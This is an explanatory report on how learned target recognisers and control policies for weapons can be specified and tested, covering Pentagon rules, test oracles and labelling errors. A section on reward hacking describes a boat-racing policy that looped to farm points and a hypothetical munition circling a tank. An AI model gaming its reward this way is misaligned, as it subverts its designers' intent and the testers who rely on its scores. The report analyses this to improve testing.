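# Specifications and test oracles for machine-learned weapons functions

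## How weapons are tested and what a learned function is

Armed forces test a weapon to find out whether it does what its users need before they rely on it. Testers traditionally check the weapon against a written statement of what it should do. Some newer weapons contain software that engineers trained on data, such as photographs of vehicles or simulated flights, instead of writing its rules. They trained it until its outputs were good enough to use. A *learned weapons function* is a perception or decision function produced by this kind of training. It may lack a *specification*, a statement precise enough to determine which outputs are acceptable for each input. Testers may also lack a *test oracle*, the software engineers' term for any procedure, record or person that can decide whether an output in a test was correct.

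The example used throughout is an invented loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. Its camera software must find armoured fighting vehicles, such as tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, in an area that also holds civilian traffic. The example is not based on a real weapon, and all its figures are made up.

### From user need to pass or fail

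The munition's battery, which involves no learning, is the first example. The procedure begins with a user need. Infantry commanders want a munition that can wait over a valley while scouts locate the enemy. Staff officers turn this need into a requirement, which states what the user needs the system to achieve, usually with a measurable threshold. In this case, the munition must stay airborne for at least 40 minutes with its warhead aboard. Engineers then write the specification, which fixes the air temperature, the wind, the battery's charge at launch and what counts as the end of a flight.

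The testers write a test procedure from the specification. They will chill twelve munitions overnight to −10 °C, launch them one by one, and time each from launch until its battery voltage drops below a stated value. These times are the observed result. The battery passes if the shortest time is 43 minutes and fails if any is 37. The contractor cannot argue that 37 minutes was good enough, because everyone agreed on the pass mark before the first launch and the clock is an adequate oracle.

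Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification establishes that a product meets its specification, while validation establishes that a product which meets its specification also serves the need. A munition that flies for 43 minutes passes verification, but it won't meet its users' need if the scouts usually take an hour.

### Developmental testing, operational testing and legal review

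Developmental testing takes place while the design can still change. The contractor and the government's programme office test parts on benches and prototypes on instrumented ranges, looking for faults and measuring performance against the specification. They would test the munition's camera software by running it on thousands of recorded images and counting its mistakes.

Operational testing checks whether a unit equipped with the weapon can do its job. Ordinary troops use the weapon under conditions as close to combat as a test range allows, against an opposing force that hides, moves and sets out decoys. A weapon may meet its entire specification and still fail this testing, for example because its screen is unreadable in sunlight. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official who does not report to the weapons programmes, approves the operational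 test plans for major ones.

Legal review is separate from testing and is carried out by lawyers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are party to it to examine whether a new weapon can lawfully be used. The United States is not a party, but its own rules require such reviews. The rules at stake include distinction (attacks may be directed only at military objectives and combatants) and proportionality (expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage). The lawyers need the test results to know, for example, how often the munition misclassifies a bus as a troop carrier. They must still decide the legal question if the munition passes its range tests, and their approval is not evidence that the software works.

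Real testing is less orderly than this outline. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, found that Pentagon-wide test policies were not fully consistent with leading practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. Both practices matter more for software that developers may retrain every few weeks. GAO, which assessed the policies and not the quality of any weapon, made 13 recommendations.

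### How engineers train a target recogniser

The munition's camera software is a target recogniser. It is built around a neural network, a long series of calculations that turns the pixel values of an image into a number. The number depends on millions of adjustable values in the network, called weights.

Engineers train the network on labelled examples, without ever writing down what an armoured vehicle looks like. They collect images of armoured vehicles and of everything else the camera is likely to see, and people label each image 1 for an armoured fighting vehicle or 0 for anything else. The network starts with more or less random weights, so its first outputs are useless. It gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and a formula called the loss function converts the gap between score and label into a penalty. The training software then calculates which small change to each weight would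 reduce the penalty, and makes those changes. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. When the penalty on a separate set of images stops falling, the engineers freeze the weights and install the network in the munition.

A score is not yet a decision. The engineers add a decision threshold *t*, and the software reports a target whenever the score *s* for an object satisfies *s* ≥ *t*. People choose this number after training. (A score of 0.9 need not mean that the software is right nine times in ten. Whether it does is a matter for measurement.)

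To measure how well the recogniser works, testers need the ground truth, the recorded fact about what each object in the test really was. They then calculate two rates:

- detection rate = targets reported as targets ÷ all targets in the test
- false alarm rate = non-targets reported as targets ÷ all non-targets in the test

Suppose that the testers show the munition's recogniser 200 armoured fighting vehicles and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and score the same network at three thresholds.

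| Threshold *t* | Armoured vehicles reported (of 200) | Detection rate | Civilian vehicles reported (of 1,000) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 194 | 97% | 80 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 180 | 90% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 140 | 70% | 3 | 0.3% |

With a higher threshold, the weapon strikes fewer civilian vehicles but misses more tanks. Only a better network, usually one trained on better data, improves both rates together. The right row depends on how the user weighs a missed tank against a struck bus and on what the law permits, so it can't be determined by mathematics alone.

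The false alarm rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Here the denominator is the number of civilian vehicles. But a recogniser can also mistake a barn or a shadow for a tank, and a stretch of countryside has no definite number of non-targets, so testers often count false alarms per hour of flight or per square kilometre searched. Two contractors' false alarm figures can't be compared until both state which denominator they used.

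With the rates defined, staff officers can write a requirement much like the one for the battery: in daylight, from 300 to 800 metres away, the munition shall report at least 90% of armoured fighting vehicles and at most 2% of civilian vehicles. Testers can score the munition against this requirement, but it sets only two overall rates and does not specify which output is acceptable for any particular image. This makes the classical procedure harder to apply to learned functions.

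### Control policies and language-model agents

The recogniser is trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. A learned control policy is a function that turns the munition's current situation (position, speed, wind, camera image) into its next action, such as a turn or a dive. Engineers often train such policies by reinforcement learning. The policy flies in a simulator, and the designers write a formula, called the reward, that adds points for results such as reaching the target and deducts them for crashing or wasting battery. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make actions that led to higher totals more likely.

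The right action at a given moment has no label, and many different flight paths can be good. Each action also changes what the munition encounters next, so testers cannot rely on stored images alone. They have to run and judge whole flights.

A language-model agent differs even more from the recogniser. Its developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They connect it to tools such as maps, sensor feeds and message channels, and run it in a loop in which the model writes out a step, a tool executes it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The agent receives its task in words at the time of use. One agent might summarise scouts' reports in the morning and propose a search area for the munition in the afternoon, and nobody could list its inputs in advance.

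Such agents are so far a comparison for weapons testing. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The dispute arose when Anthropic, an AI company, refused to allow its models to be used in this way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier systems were not yet reliable enough to be used in such weapons.

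### What the Pentagon's rules ask of testing

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, and there is still no agreed international definition of these weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

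The invented munition is autonomous under the directive if its operator sends it to attack any armoured fighting vehicle it finds in a valley, because a type of vehicle does not count as a specific group. Three senior officials must then approve it before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. Each approval requires a legal review. If the operator must confirm each vehicle before the munition dives, the same munition with the same recogniser is semi-autonomous and needs no such approval. The testing duties apply in both cases. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals in urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing.

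Systems must go through verification, validation and realistic developmental and operational testing to give "sufficient confidence" that they will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or consult the operator. For systems with AI, testers must confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements" and that developers can quickly reprogram it on new data. Changes made after initial operational testing must also be tested, and the armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that require more testing.

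The department sets no numerical limits for any of this. It asks for unintended engagements at "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean driving the risk down by never engaging. That rules out setting the threshold in the table above so high that the munition never reports anything, although doing so would produce no false alarms. Each programme has to decide where the acceptable level lies between the table's rows. The directive also tasks a senior official with overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for all *non-AI* elements of these weapons. For the AI elements, the matching phrase covers only how to implement the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. Judging whether a system is "robust according to design requirements" therefore depends on a requirements document that someone else has to write.

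The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), gives more detail on method and divides data into four sets. Developers fit the model on training data and tune it on validation data from the same population. Developers and testers share a third set, the test data, to assess the finished model. The fourth set, the independent test data, shares no items with the others, and the testers withhold it from the developers. It should represent real operations and include examples unlike anything in training. For the munition, that might mean footage the testers shot themselves over unfamiliar terrain. Testers must also evaluate the model as installed, since compressing a network to fit a small onboard computer can alter its outputs.

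The manual focuses on supervised learning, which the department regards as the most mature area for such testing. It does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, though the department intends to revise it once test procedures for them mature. Of the functions described above, the manual covers only the recogniser. A munition with a flight policy trained by reinforcement learning would still need all the testing required under the directive, but the manual contains no procedure for carrying it out.

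Both layers of rules are changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and made its review annual. Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter that such a short deadline left doubt about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). A search in early December 2026 found no new text and no report of one. The department may have issued an update without publishing it, but the 2023 version is the latest whose testing provisions outsiders can read.

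The President also ordered standardised test methods for national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials were to submit the methods to the White House "at appropriate classification levels", so they may never become public. NOTUS reported in June, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law.

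Outsiders can't easily see how closely programmes follow the existing rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. The best recent evidence comes from a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets, which NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covered in October. Four of the ten said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, a 2021 memo that stresses verification and monitoring. Testers will later have to score the systems against those requirements. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The sample is small, at ten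 projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

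## What a specification is and what a trained system has instead

The requirement drafted for the munition's recogniser leaves open what the right output is for any particular image. A specification would settle it.

### Requirement and specification

Formally, a specification is a relation between inputs and acceptable outputs. Let *X* be the set of possible inputs, here every image the camera could deliver, and *Y* the set of possible outputs, here "target" and "no target". The specification *S* is the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *y* is an acceptable output for *x*. A system *f* meets the specification if and only if (*x*, *f*(*x*)) is in *S* for every input *x* within the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which its makers claim it works.

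*S* may accept several outputs for one input. A function that estimates the distance to a vehicle might be free to give any answer within 10 metres of the true distance. For a yes-or-no recogniser, however, accepting both outputs leaves the image undecided. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call a specification complete if it admits exactly one output for each legal input, and partial if it leaves some outputs open. (By this strict wording the distance tolerance is only partial, though a tester could apply it to every answer.)

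Compare the requirement "recognise armoured vehicles in 95% of cases". In a test with 200 armoured vehicles it permits ten misses, and there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose which ten. One recogniser might miss ten vehicles scattered through the test, while another misses the only ten that stood in snow. Both pass, although they would behave very differently in winter. Written out, the requirement is

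P( *f*(*x*) = target | *f*\*(*x*) = target ) ≥ 0.95

where *f*\*(*x*) is the correct answer for image *x*. In words, when an image really shows a target, the recogniser must report it with a probability of at least 95%. Someone still has to decide which collection of images the probability refers to, and someone has to supply *f*\*. But *f*\* is exactly what a complete specification would contain. The requirement presupposes a specification without providing one.

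### Label guides, data, loss functions and human baselines

In most projects the nearest thing to a specification is the label guide, the instructions for the people who label the training images. The best evidence on these guides comes from work on self-driving cars. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research organisations. One said that a guide cannot be concise and also cover every detail. Another had found that each attempt to define the rare cases revealed more exceptions. Vague definitions left labellers unsure, for example, whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

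In a companion paper, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) report that different people may label the same vehicle as a car, a truck or a van. A verification specialist pointed out that nobody can write instructions for situations nobody has thought of. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) offers a template that breaks a guide into small, checkable rules for standard cases, edge cases and exceptions. This should reduce ambiguity, but only in the cases that someone has listed. A label guide also depends on what its human readers already know. The rule "Label any vehicle with a gun turret as armoured" works because labellers know what a turret looks like.

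The training set is a finite list of images with the labels that labellers gave them. Military training sets can be very large. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs platform draws on millions of battlefield images and other data, including pictures of tanks, artillery and infantry. But even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10^24,082 forms. Nearly all are meaningless speckle, but those that show a vehicle still vastly outnumber the images in any archive.

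The loss function adds no information about new images, because it has no value where there is no label. A reward function, by contrast, can score any simulated flight, including flights that nobody foresaw. It therefore describes much more fully what a control policy should do, although the behavior it describes may be wrong.

Users may also ask for a system that "detects targets as well as humans". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) warns that such comparisons are hard to establish. The request could mean matching people at their best, matching them on average, or failing badly less often than they do, and the people could be the best observers or average ones. If five gunners find 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the vehicles in the same footage, a recogniser that finds 88% beats their average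 of 84% but does worse than two of them. The guidebook adds that human baselines are especially variable for the tasks likely to be given to AI. Machine performance also varies, but in a different way, because small changes in the scene can alter the results.

Seven months later, the same office took a more favorable view of human performance standards. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends them as baselines for autonomous systems, but acknowledges that suitable standards may not exist or apply and that the tools for using them are still in development. The two documents are compatible if the user specifies the people, the footage, the time allowed and the measure. But the requirement is then an ordinary number again, such as 84% on this footage, and it leaves individual images undecided, as the 95% requirement did.

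### The argument that learned perception cannot be specified

All this might only show that engineers have been lazy about writing specifications. Some argue that the problem goes deeper. Salay and Czarnecki, building on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, suggest that perception may not be completely specifiable at all, and use the example of recognising a pedestrian. Applied to the munition, the argument runs as follows:

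1. People know what an armoured fighting vehicle looks like from examples and not from a definition.
2. No finite rule over pixel values captures what they know.
3. So nobody can derive the correct output for each image before the test.

Relying on examples is more plausible for pedestrians than for tanks. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but Salay and Czarnecki note that a person in a wheelchair also counts. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests that engineers write "person" instead to capture what they mean. Armies and diplomats, by contrast, define military equipment in some detail. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe requires a tracked battle tank to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and to carry a gun of at least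 75 mm calibre that can turn through 360 degrees. However, this definition applies to vehicles, not images, and a photograph doesn't show how much a vehicle weighs.

A trained network with frozen weights is a finite rule over pixel values, but engineers lack a rule that people can read and check independently of any trained network. When they try to write one, they run into what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. They can define a tank by its hull, turret and tracks, but they must then define each of those parts in pixels, which is no easier.

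An armed pickup, a civilian truck with a machine gun bolted to its bed, has no armour, so a definition of "armoured vehicle" excludes it and the munition should ignore it. If the infantry commanders want such trucks attacked, they have asked for the wrong category and can correct the requirement in one sentence. Crews sometimes weld steel plates to these trucks, and then somebody has to decide how much plate makes a vehicle armoured. The threshold will be arbitrary, but people can set it without collecting any examples.

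A tank mostly hidden under netting is still a tank, so a rule about vehicles requires the recogniser to report it. But no sensible tester would fail a recogniser for missing a tank when only two pixels of it are visible. The specification also needs a rule about how much of the vehicle must be visible, and that rule has to be about images.

Wrecks are a harder case if the users want to count only tanks that can still move or shoot as targets. A burnt-out hull without its turret is clearly "no target", but a tank with a ruined engine and an empty gun may look exactly like a working one. The same image can then have opposite correct outputs in two situations, so no rule over pixels, however long, can be right in both.

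A captured vehicle raises the same difficulty even when it is in full working order. Russian and Ukrainian forces both use T-72 tanks, and each side has captured some from the other. A captured tank now belongs to whichever army its crew serves, and a painted marking may be the only sign of this in the image. Even a T-72 expert cannot see who is inside, so more training examples would not help.

The argument's conclusion holds for different reasons in different cases. No specification over images can settle the wreck or the captured tank, because the image doesn't contain the answer. The remedy is to get more information, for instance from scouts, or to claim less about what the recogniser detects ("a T-72" instead of "an enemy tank"). For the pickup and the hidden tank, people can decide what the right answer is, but they still can't define it in terms of pixels. Testers can still know the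 right answer on a range where they parked the vehicles themselves. But they have no way to derive it for images that nobody has staged or labelled, which will be most of the images a weapon processes in use.

### Can the data set be the specification?

One reply is that, since people teach the concept by example, the examples are the specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* says that data may sometimes be the only way to specify the intended function, in which case the specification is complete only if the data are representative. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) calls training data a large, indirect part of the design specification, because engineers can design the data but not the trained model. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the data as an implicit specification that is not mathematically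 precise.

A data set cannot literally be the specification. If it were, a program that stored every training image with its label and answered "no target" to everything else would meet the specification perfectly, yet miss every tank in a new image. And if a labeller had marked a bus as a troop carrier, reporting that bus as a troop carrier would be correct by definition, and nobody could call the label a mistake. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) treats the data set as an enumerated version of the specification, but it also asks engineers to validate every pair against the specification before training, which they can only do if they have a specification from somewhere else.

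Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute on similar grounds. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, but a training set is always incomplete and may under-represent the rare cases that matter most for safety. They would still specify the data formally. In their adaptation of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, engineers write the strongest partial specification they can and a separate specification of what the data set must contain. For the munition, the data specification might include minimum numbers of images of wrecks, partly hidden tanks and buses in snow. This is sensible because it makes gaps in the data visible, although it doesn't determine the right output for an image outside the data set.

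### How far partial specifications go

Another reply is that testers don't need a complete specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommends relaxing the demand for one in functions such as perception and requiring partial specifications where possible. A partial specification can state a necessary condition. For example, if no crewed armoured vehicle in the enemy's army is shorter than 3 metres, a report of a 2-metre one is wrong. It can also state an invariant, which is a change to the input that should not change the output. A tank should still be reported as a tank when it moves to the left of the picture. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest constraints from context, such as that a human figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. The munition's equivalent might be a rule against reporting any vehicle inside friendly lines, which would prevent it from reporting many captured tanks.

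Partial specifications can support proofs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes perception contracts, which state the set of outputs a learned perception module may produce in each true situation. Suppose the contract allows the munition's distance estimate to be anything from 480 to 520 metres when the true distance is 500. Engineers can then try to prove that the flight controller keeps the munition inside its corridor for every estimate in that range. Researchers have used this approach to prove that a car stays in its lane. The proof depends on the module's outputs staying within the contract, and the researchers checked this only on sampled data because camera software and its surroundings are so complex.

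Cars also have a safe fallback that weapons mostly lack. Salay and Czarnecki propose surrounding a learned component with a simpler, fully specified one. To avoid collisions, a car may only need to tell objects from empty road, since braking for every object also protects pedestrians. A munition that treated every object as civilian would be equally harmless, but it would never attack anything, and that would not satisfy the Pentagon's directive. Engineers can still specify some limits completely, such as no dive outside a marked area or after a set time. These limits restrict where and when a mistake can happen, but the recogniser must still tell a bus from a troop carrier inside the area.

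For the hidden tank, a natural limit is what people can still see. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into requirements that a computer can check. They showed pictures to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each contained a car. Some pictures were originals, and others had one of eight alterations, such as frost, blur or changed brightness. The team measured the visible damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for the point at which human performance dropped significantly, which for frost was 0.84. Their correctness requirement is that a recogniser must be at least as accurate on pictures altered up to that point as on the originals. A companion requirement is only that its answers stay stable under the alterations, which testers can check without any ground truth.

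None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though several came close. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.5% to 99.1% under random noise. They were not surprised, since nobody had trained these networks on the full range of alterations that people tolerate.

This reply is the most useful one for a tester because it replaces an arbitrary limit with a measured one. But the measurements don't transfer. The limit for frost was 0.61 on a second collection of smaller, blurrier pictures, so an army would have to repeat the experiment with footage from its own cameras. The correctness requirement also covers only the loss of accuracy. In a small worked example by Hu and colleagues, a network passes even though it classifies only one picture in three correctly, both before and after the brightness changes. And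 a standard based on human sight doesn't help with the captured tank, whose ownership people can't see, or with camouflage good enough to fool them.

### Reward hacking

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* observes that engineers can typically state the desired properties of a control function in precise mathematics, but can't do so for perception. A precise specification for a control policy can still be wrong, however. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool and avoid other objects. The rule "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts the order to grasp the tool. If engineers list the forbidden objects instead, the arm can hit anything missing from the list and still comply.

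Reinforcement learning is good at finding such loopholes, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the highest total. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, documented a well-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a policy to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The policy found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average about 20% more than human players.

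The policy met its specification, but the specification was bad. A tester who checked only the score would have passed the boat, so verification succeeded but validation failed. A munition could fail in the same way if its designers rewarded every second its camera kept a tank in view, since the best policy might be to circle the tank until the battery ran out. The Department of Defense's February guidebook accordingly lists how developers choose the reward among the things testers benefit from knowing.

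### Were template recognisers any better specified?

Computers recognised targets long before engineers used deep neural networks for the task. Many older recognisers stored templates, such as outlines of a tank from various angles. The software slid each template across the image, calculated how well it matched, and reported a target when the match exceeded a threshold. The Department of Defense's February guidebook calls AI built from hand-written procedures "just software", which standard test methods can handle.

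The template recogniser had a complete specification of its arithmetic, but no specification of what counts as a tank in an image. Given the templates and the image, the formula determines the match score. If the score should be 0.72 and the program returns 0.65, everyone agrees that the program has a bug. But suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the formula gives 0.72 for a bus with a ladder on its roof. The program then meets its specification and reports the bus as a tank. Wrecks and captured vehicles were as hard for the recogniser as they are for a network.

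The template recogniser's real advantage was that people could read it. An engineer who sees that every stored outline shows the turret facing forward can predict trouble with a turned turret and write a test for it, but cannot find such a gap by reading a neural network's millions of weights. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 remain usable when software is unreadable or has no specification, giving more weight to the strongly recommended methods. For readable software without a specification, which is roughly the template recogniser's position, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remained. For unreadable software with a specification, 97% of the testing methods remained but only 26% of the verification methods. They gave no score for software that is both unreadable and unspecified, as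 a neural network usually is.

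## Who or what can say that an output was correct

Testers can score a recogniser without a complete specification if somebody or something supplies the right answer for each test image. A clock was enough for the battery, but testers of a recogniser usually rely on a record of which vehicle stood where, and such records are scarce outside a test range.

### Test oracles and "non-testable" programs

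The term "test oracle" dates from William Howden's 1978 work on software testing. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications on test oracles and related topics. Its definition allows an oracle to give no verdict on some tests. It compares real oracles with an ideal one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

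The rule against reporting armoured vehicles shorter than 3 metres is complete if the enemy has no armoured vehicles that short, because it then never rejects a correct report. It is not sound, because it accepts a report that a 12-metre bus is a tank. Most partial oracles likewise give useful evidence when they reject an output, but little evidence that an output is correct when they accept it.

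Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where the verdict comes from. A specified oracle checks the output against a formal specification, which can be written for the munition's rule against diving outside a marked area. A derived oracle uses other evidence, such as the output of an earlier version or of a rival program. An implicit oracle detects behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. It would catch camera software that freezes in flight, but not software that reports a bus as a tank. A human oracle is a person who judges the output. Only 56 of the 694 publications dealt with the lack of an automated oracle, although Barr and colleagues observe that most testers in industry have to check outputs by hand.

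Any of these oracles can be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, in which the tester passes a program that did something wrong, from a false alarm, in which the tester fails one that behaved properly. A target recogniser also produces misses and false alarms, so testers have to distinguish its errors from the oracle's.

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" if people had written them "in order to determine the answer in the first place". If somebody already knew the answer, nobody would need the program. A recogniser fits this description when its camera points at an unknown vehicle behind enemy lines, but not when it points at a tank that testers have parked on a range. Whether a recogniser is testable therefore depends on the setting as well as the program. (For some judgements, such as whether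 expected civilian harm is excessive, there is no agreed oracle in any setting.)

### Ground truth on the range, in simulation and in the field

On a range, testers know what each vehicle is, and they establish its position by parking it at a surveyed spot or fitting it with a satellite-navigation logger. They then compare the munition's reports with these records. They still need a rule for matching reports to vehicles, which would settle, for example, whether a report 15 metres from the nearest tank counts as that tank.

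The software that generates a simulated scene places every vehicle in it, so the labels are exact. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) scored ten operators on 1,560 simulated radar images, which was possible because the researchers knew which images contained a missile launcher. However, a simulator can't provide evidence that a real sensor would have produced the same picture, so a recogniser that correctly identifies a simulated tank may still misidentify the real one.

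Field recordings come without a log of what they show. If a drone filmed a column of vehicles behind enemy lines last month, nobody inspected the vehicles up close, so labellers must identify them from the same pixels that the recogniser receives.

Ship detection is a public example of inferring the correct answer from another source, since many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio transponder. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes software that picks out likely ships in a satellite radar image and matches them to transponder messages according to the differences in time and distance. The messages then supply the labels. Ships that are close together could receive each other's labels, and *DarkVesselNet* (2026) recommends reporting how often matches are ambiguous or false. The method also fails for ships with their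 transponders switched off, which are the ones a navy most wants to find.

*xView3-SAR* (2022), a collection of radar images for detecting hidden fishing activity, combines the output of a detection algorithm with the judgements of professional labellers. An object counts as a vessel with high confidence if both agree, and with medium confidence if only the algorithm reports one. These grades show which labels are doubtful. But because the algorithm's output is part of the ground truth, a new recogniser may score well just because it works in a similar way.

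In combat, analysts learn late, if at all, whether an output was correct. The munition destroys its own camera, so they have to infer the result from another drone or a satellite, and their verdict can depend on which they use. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) compared labels of building damage after disasters. Labels from two satellite views of the same building disagreed in 7.4% of 16,261 pairs. Labels from satellite and drone images disagreed at least 3.92 times as often, or about 29% of the time. Burnt vehicles may be easier or harder to judge than buildings, but a disagreement this large is a reason not to trust a strike record based on one kind of sensor.

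Strike records also leave out the vehicles that the munition passed without attacking. Combat data therefore reveal false alarms more readily than missed targets. Analysts may learn that the munition hit a bus, but they will seldom learn how many tanks it failed to attack.

### Scoring a recogniser against imperfect labels

Suppose that a recogniser is right about 97% of images and that the labels, which also have only two values, are right about 97%. If their errors are independent, the recogniser and the label agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

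0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418

The recogniser appears to be right about 94.2% of the time, nearly three percentage points below its true accuracy. Even a perfect recogniser would score only 97% on these labels. If a contract demanded 98%, a contractor could meet it only with a recogniser that reproduced some of the labellers' mistakes.

The errors may well not be independent. Let *r* be the recogniser's error rate, *l* the error rate of the labels, and *b* the share of images on which both are wrong. Then

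apparent accuracy = 1 − *r* − *l* + 2*b*

The true accuracy is 1 − *r*, so the score is too high whenever *b* is greater than *l*/2. In other words, the test flatters any recogniser that repeats more than half of the labellers' mistakes. With both error rates at 3%, the results are:

| Share of label errors the recogniser repeats | Apparent accuracy (true accuracy 97%) |
|---|---|
| 3% (independent errors) | 94.2% |
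| 25% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 75% | 98.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

Label errors distort the detection rate even more when targets are rare. In the invented test with 200 armoured and 1,000 civilian vehicles, suppose the labellers get 3% of each group wrong. They correctly label 194 armoured vehicles and wrongly label 30 civilian ones as armoured, which makes 224 "armoured" labels. A perfect recogniser reports only 194 of those 224 as armoured, so its measured detection rate is about 87%, below the required 90%.

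Wrong labels distort a comparison between recognisers less than they distort the measured accuracy of any one recogniser, because they count against all of them. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of language models that write code, reports that very few models changed rank even when about 15% of the labels were corrupt. By the same reasoning, an army could use a set of labels to pick the better of two recognisers even if the labels were too poor to show that either one detects 90% of tanks. The comparison would still be unfair if the people who labelled the test had also labelled one contractor's training data, since that contractor's recogniser might have learned their labelling habits.

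### How often labellers are wrong

For labels, 97% accuracy is a reasonable assumption. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) examined samples of 200 labels from widely used image collections. Not counting doubtful labels, it found 6 that were certainly wrong in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 3 in Cityscapes, which shows street scenes.

Analysts did somewhat worse on aerial photographs. Dahan and Diskin (2018), in *COFGA*, had two teams of imagery analysts mark every vehicle and label it large or small. Experts then checked the work and found that about 4.5% of the labels were wrong, 4.3% of the detections were false, and the teams had missed about 6.2% of the vehicles. The photographs were sharp and taken in daylight, and the choice was simple, so footage of camouflaged vehicles is likely to be harder. Dahan and Diskin left the faulty cases out of their more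 detailed labelling, which makes the data cleaner but may also remove difficult vehicles from later tests.

*SULAND v2* (2026) reports that an audit of a landmine-detection data set found faults including visible targets with no label, often because labelling of a video had started too late. So many images needed correction that the team relabelled the whole data set by hand.

Military experiments show where such errors concentrate. Jeffrey (1973), in *Effect of Photo Degradation on Interpreter Performance*, analysed a US Army experiment in which trained interpreters judged whether circled areas in aerial photographs contained military targets. Changing the scale, haze or blur alone had little effect on detection, but changing two or more together made it markedly worse, mainly because interpreters mistook non-targets for targets. The operators See and colleagues tested were worse at telling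 whether a launcher was present when the background was cluttered or the vehicle faced directly towards or away from the radar.

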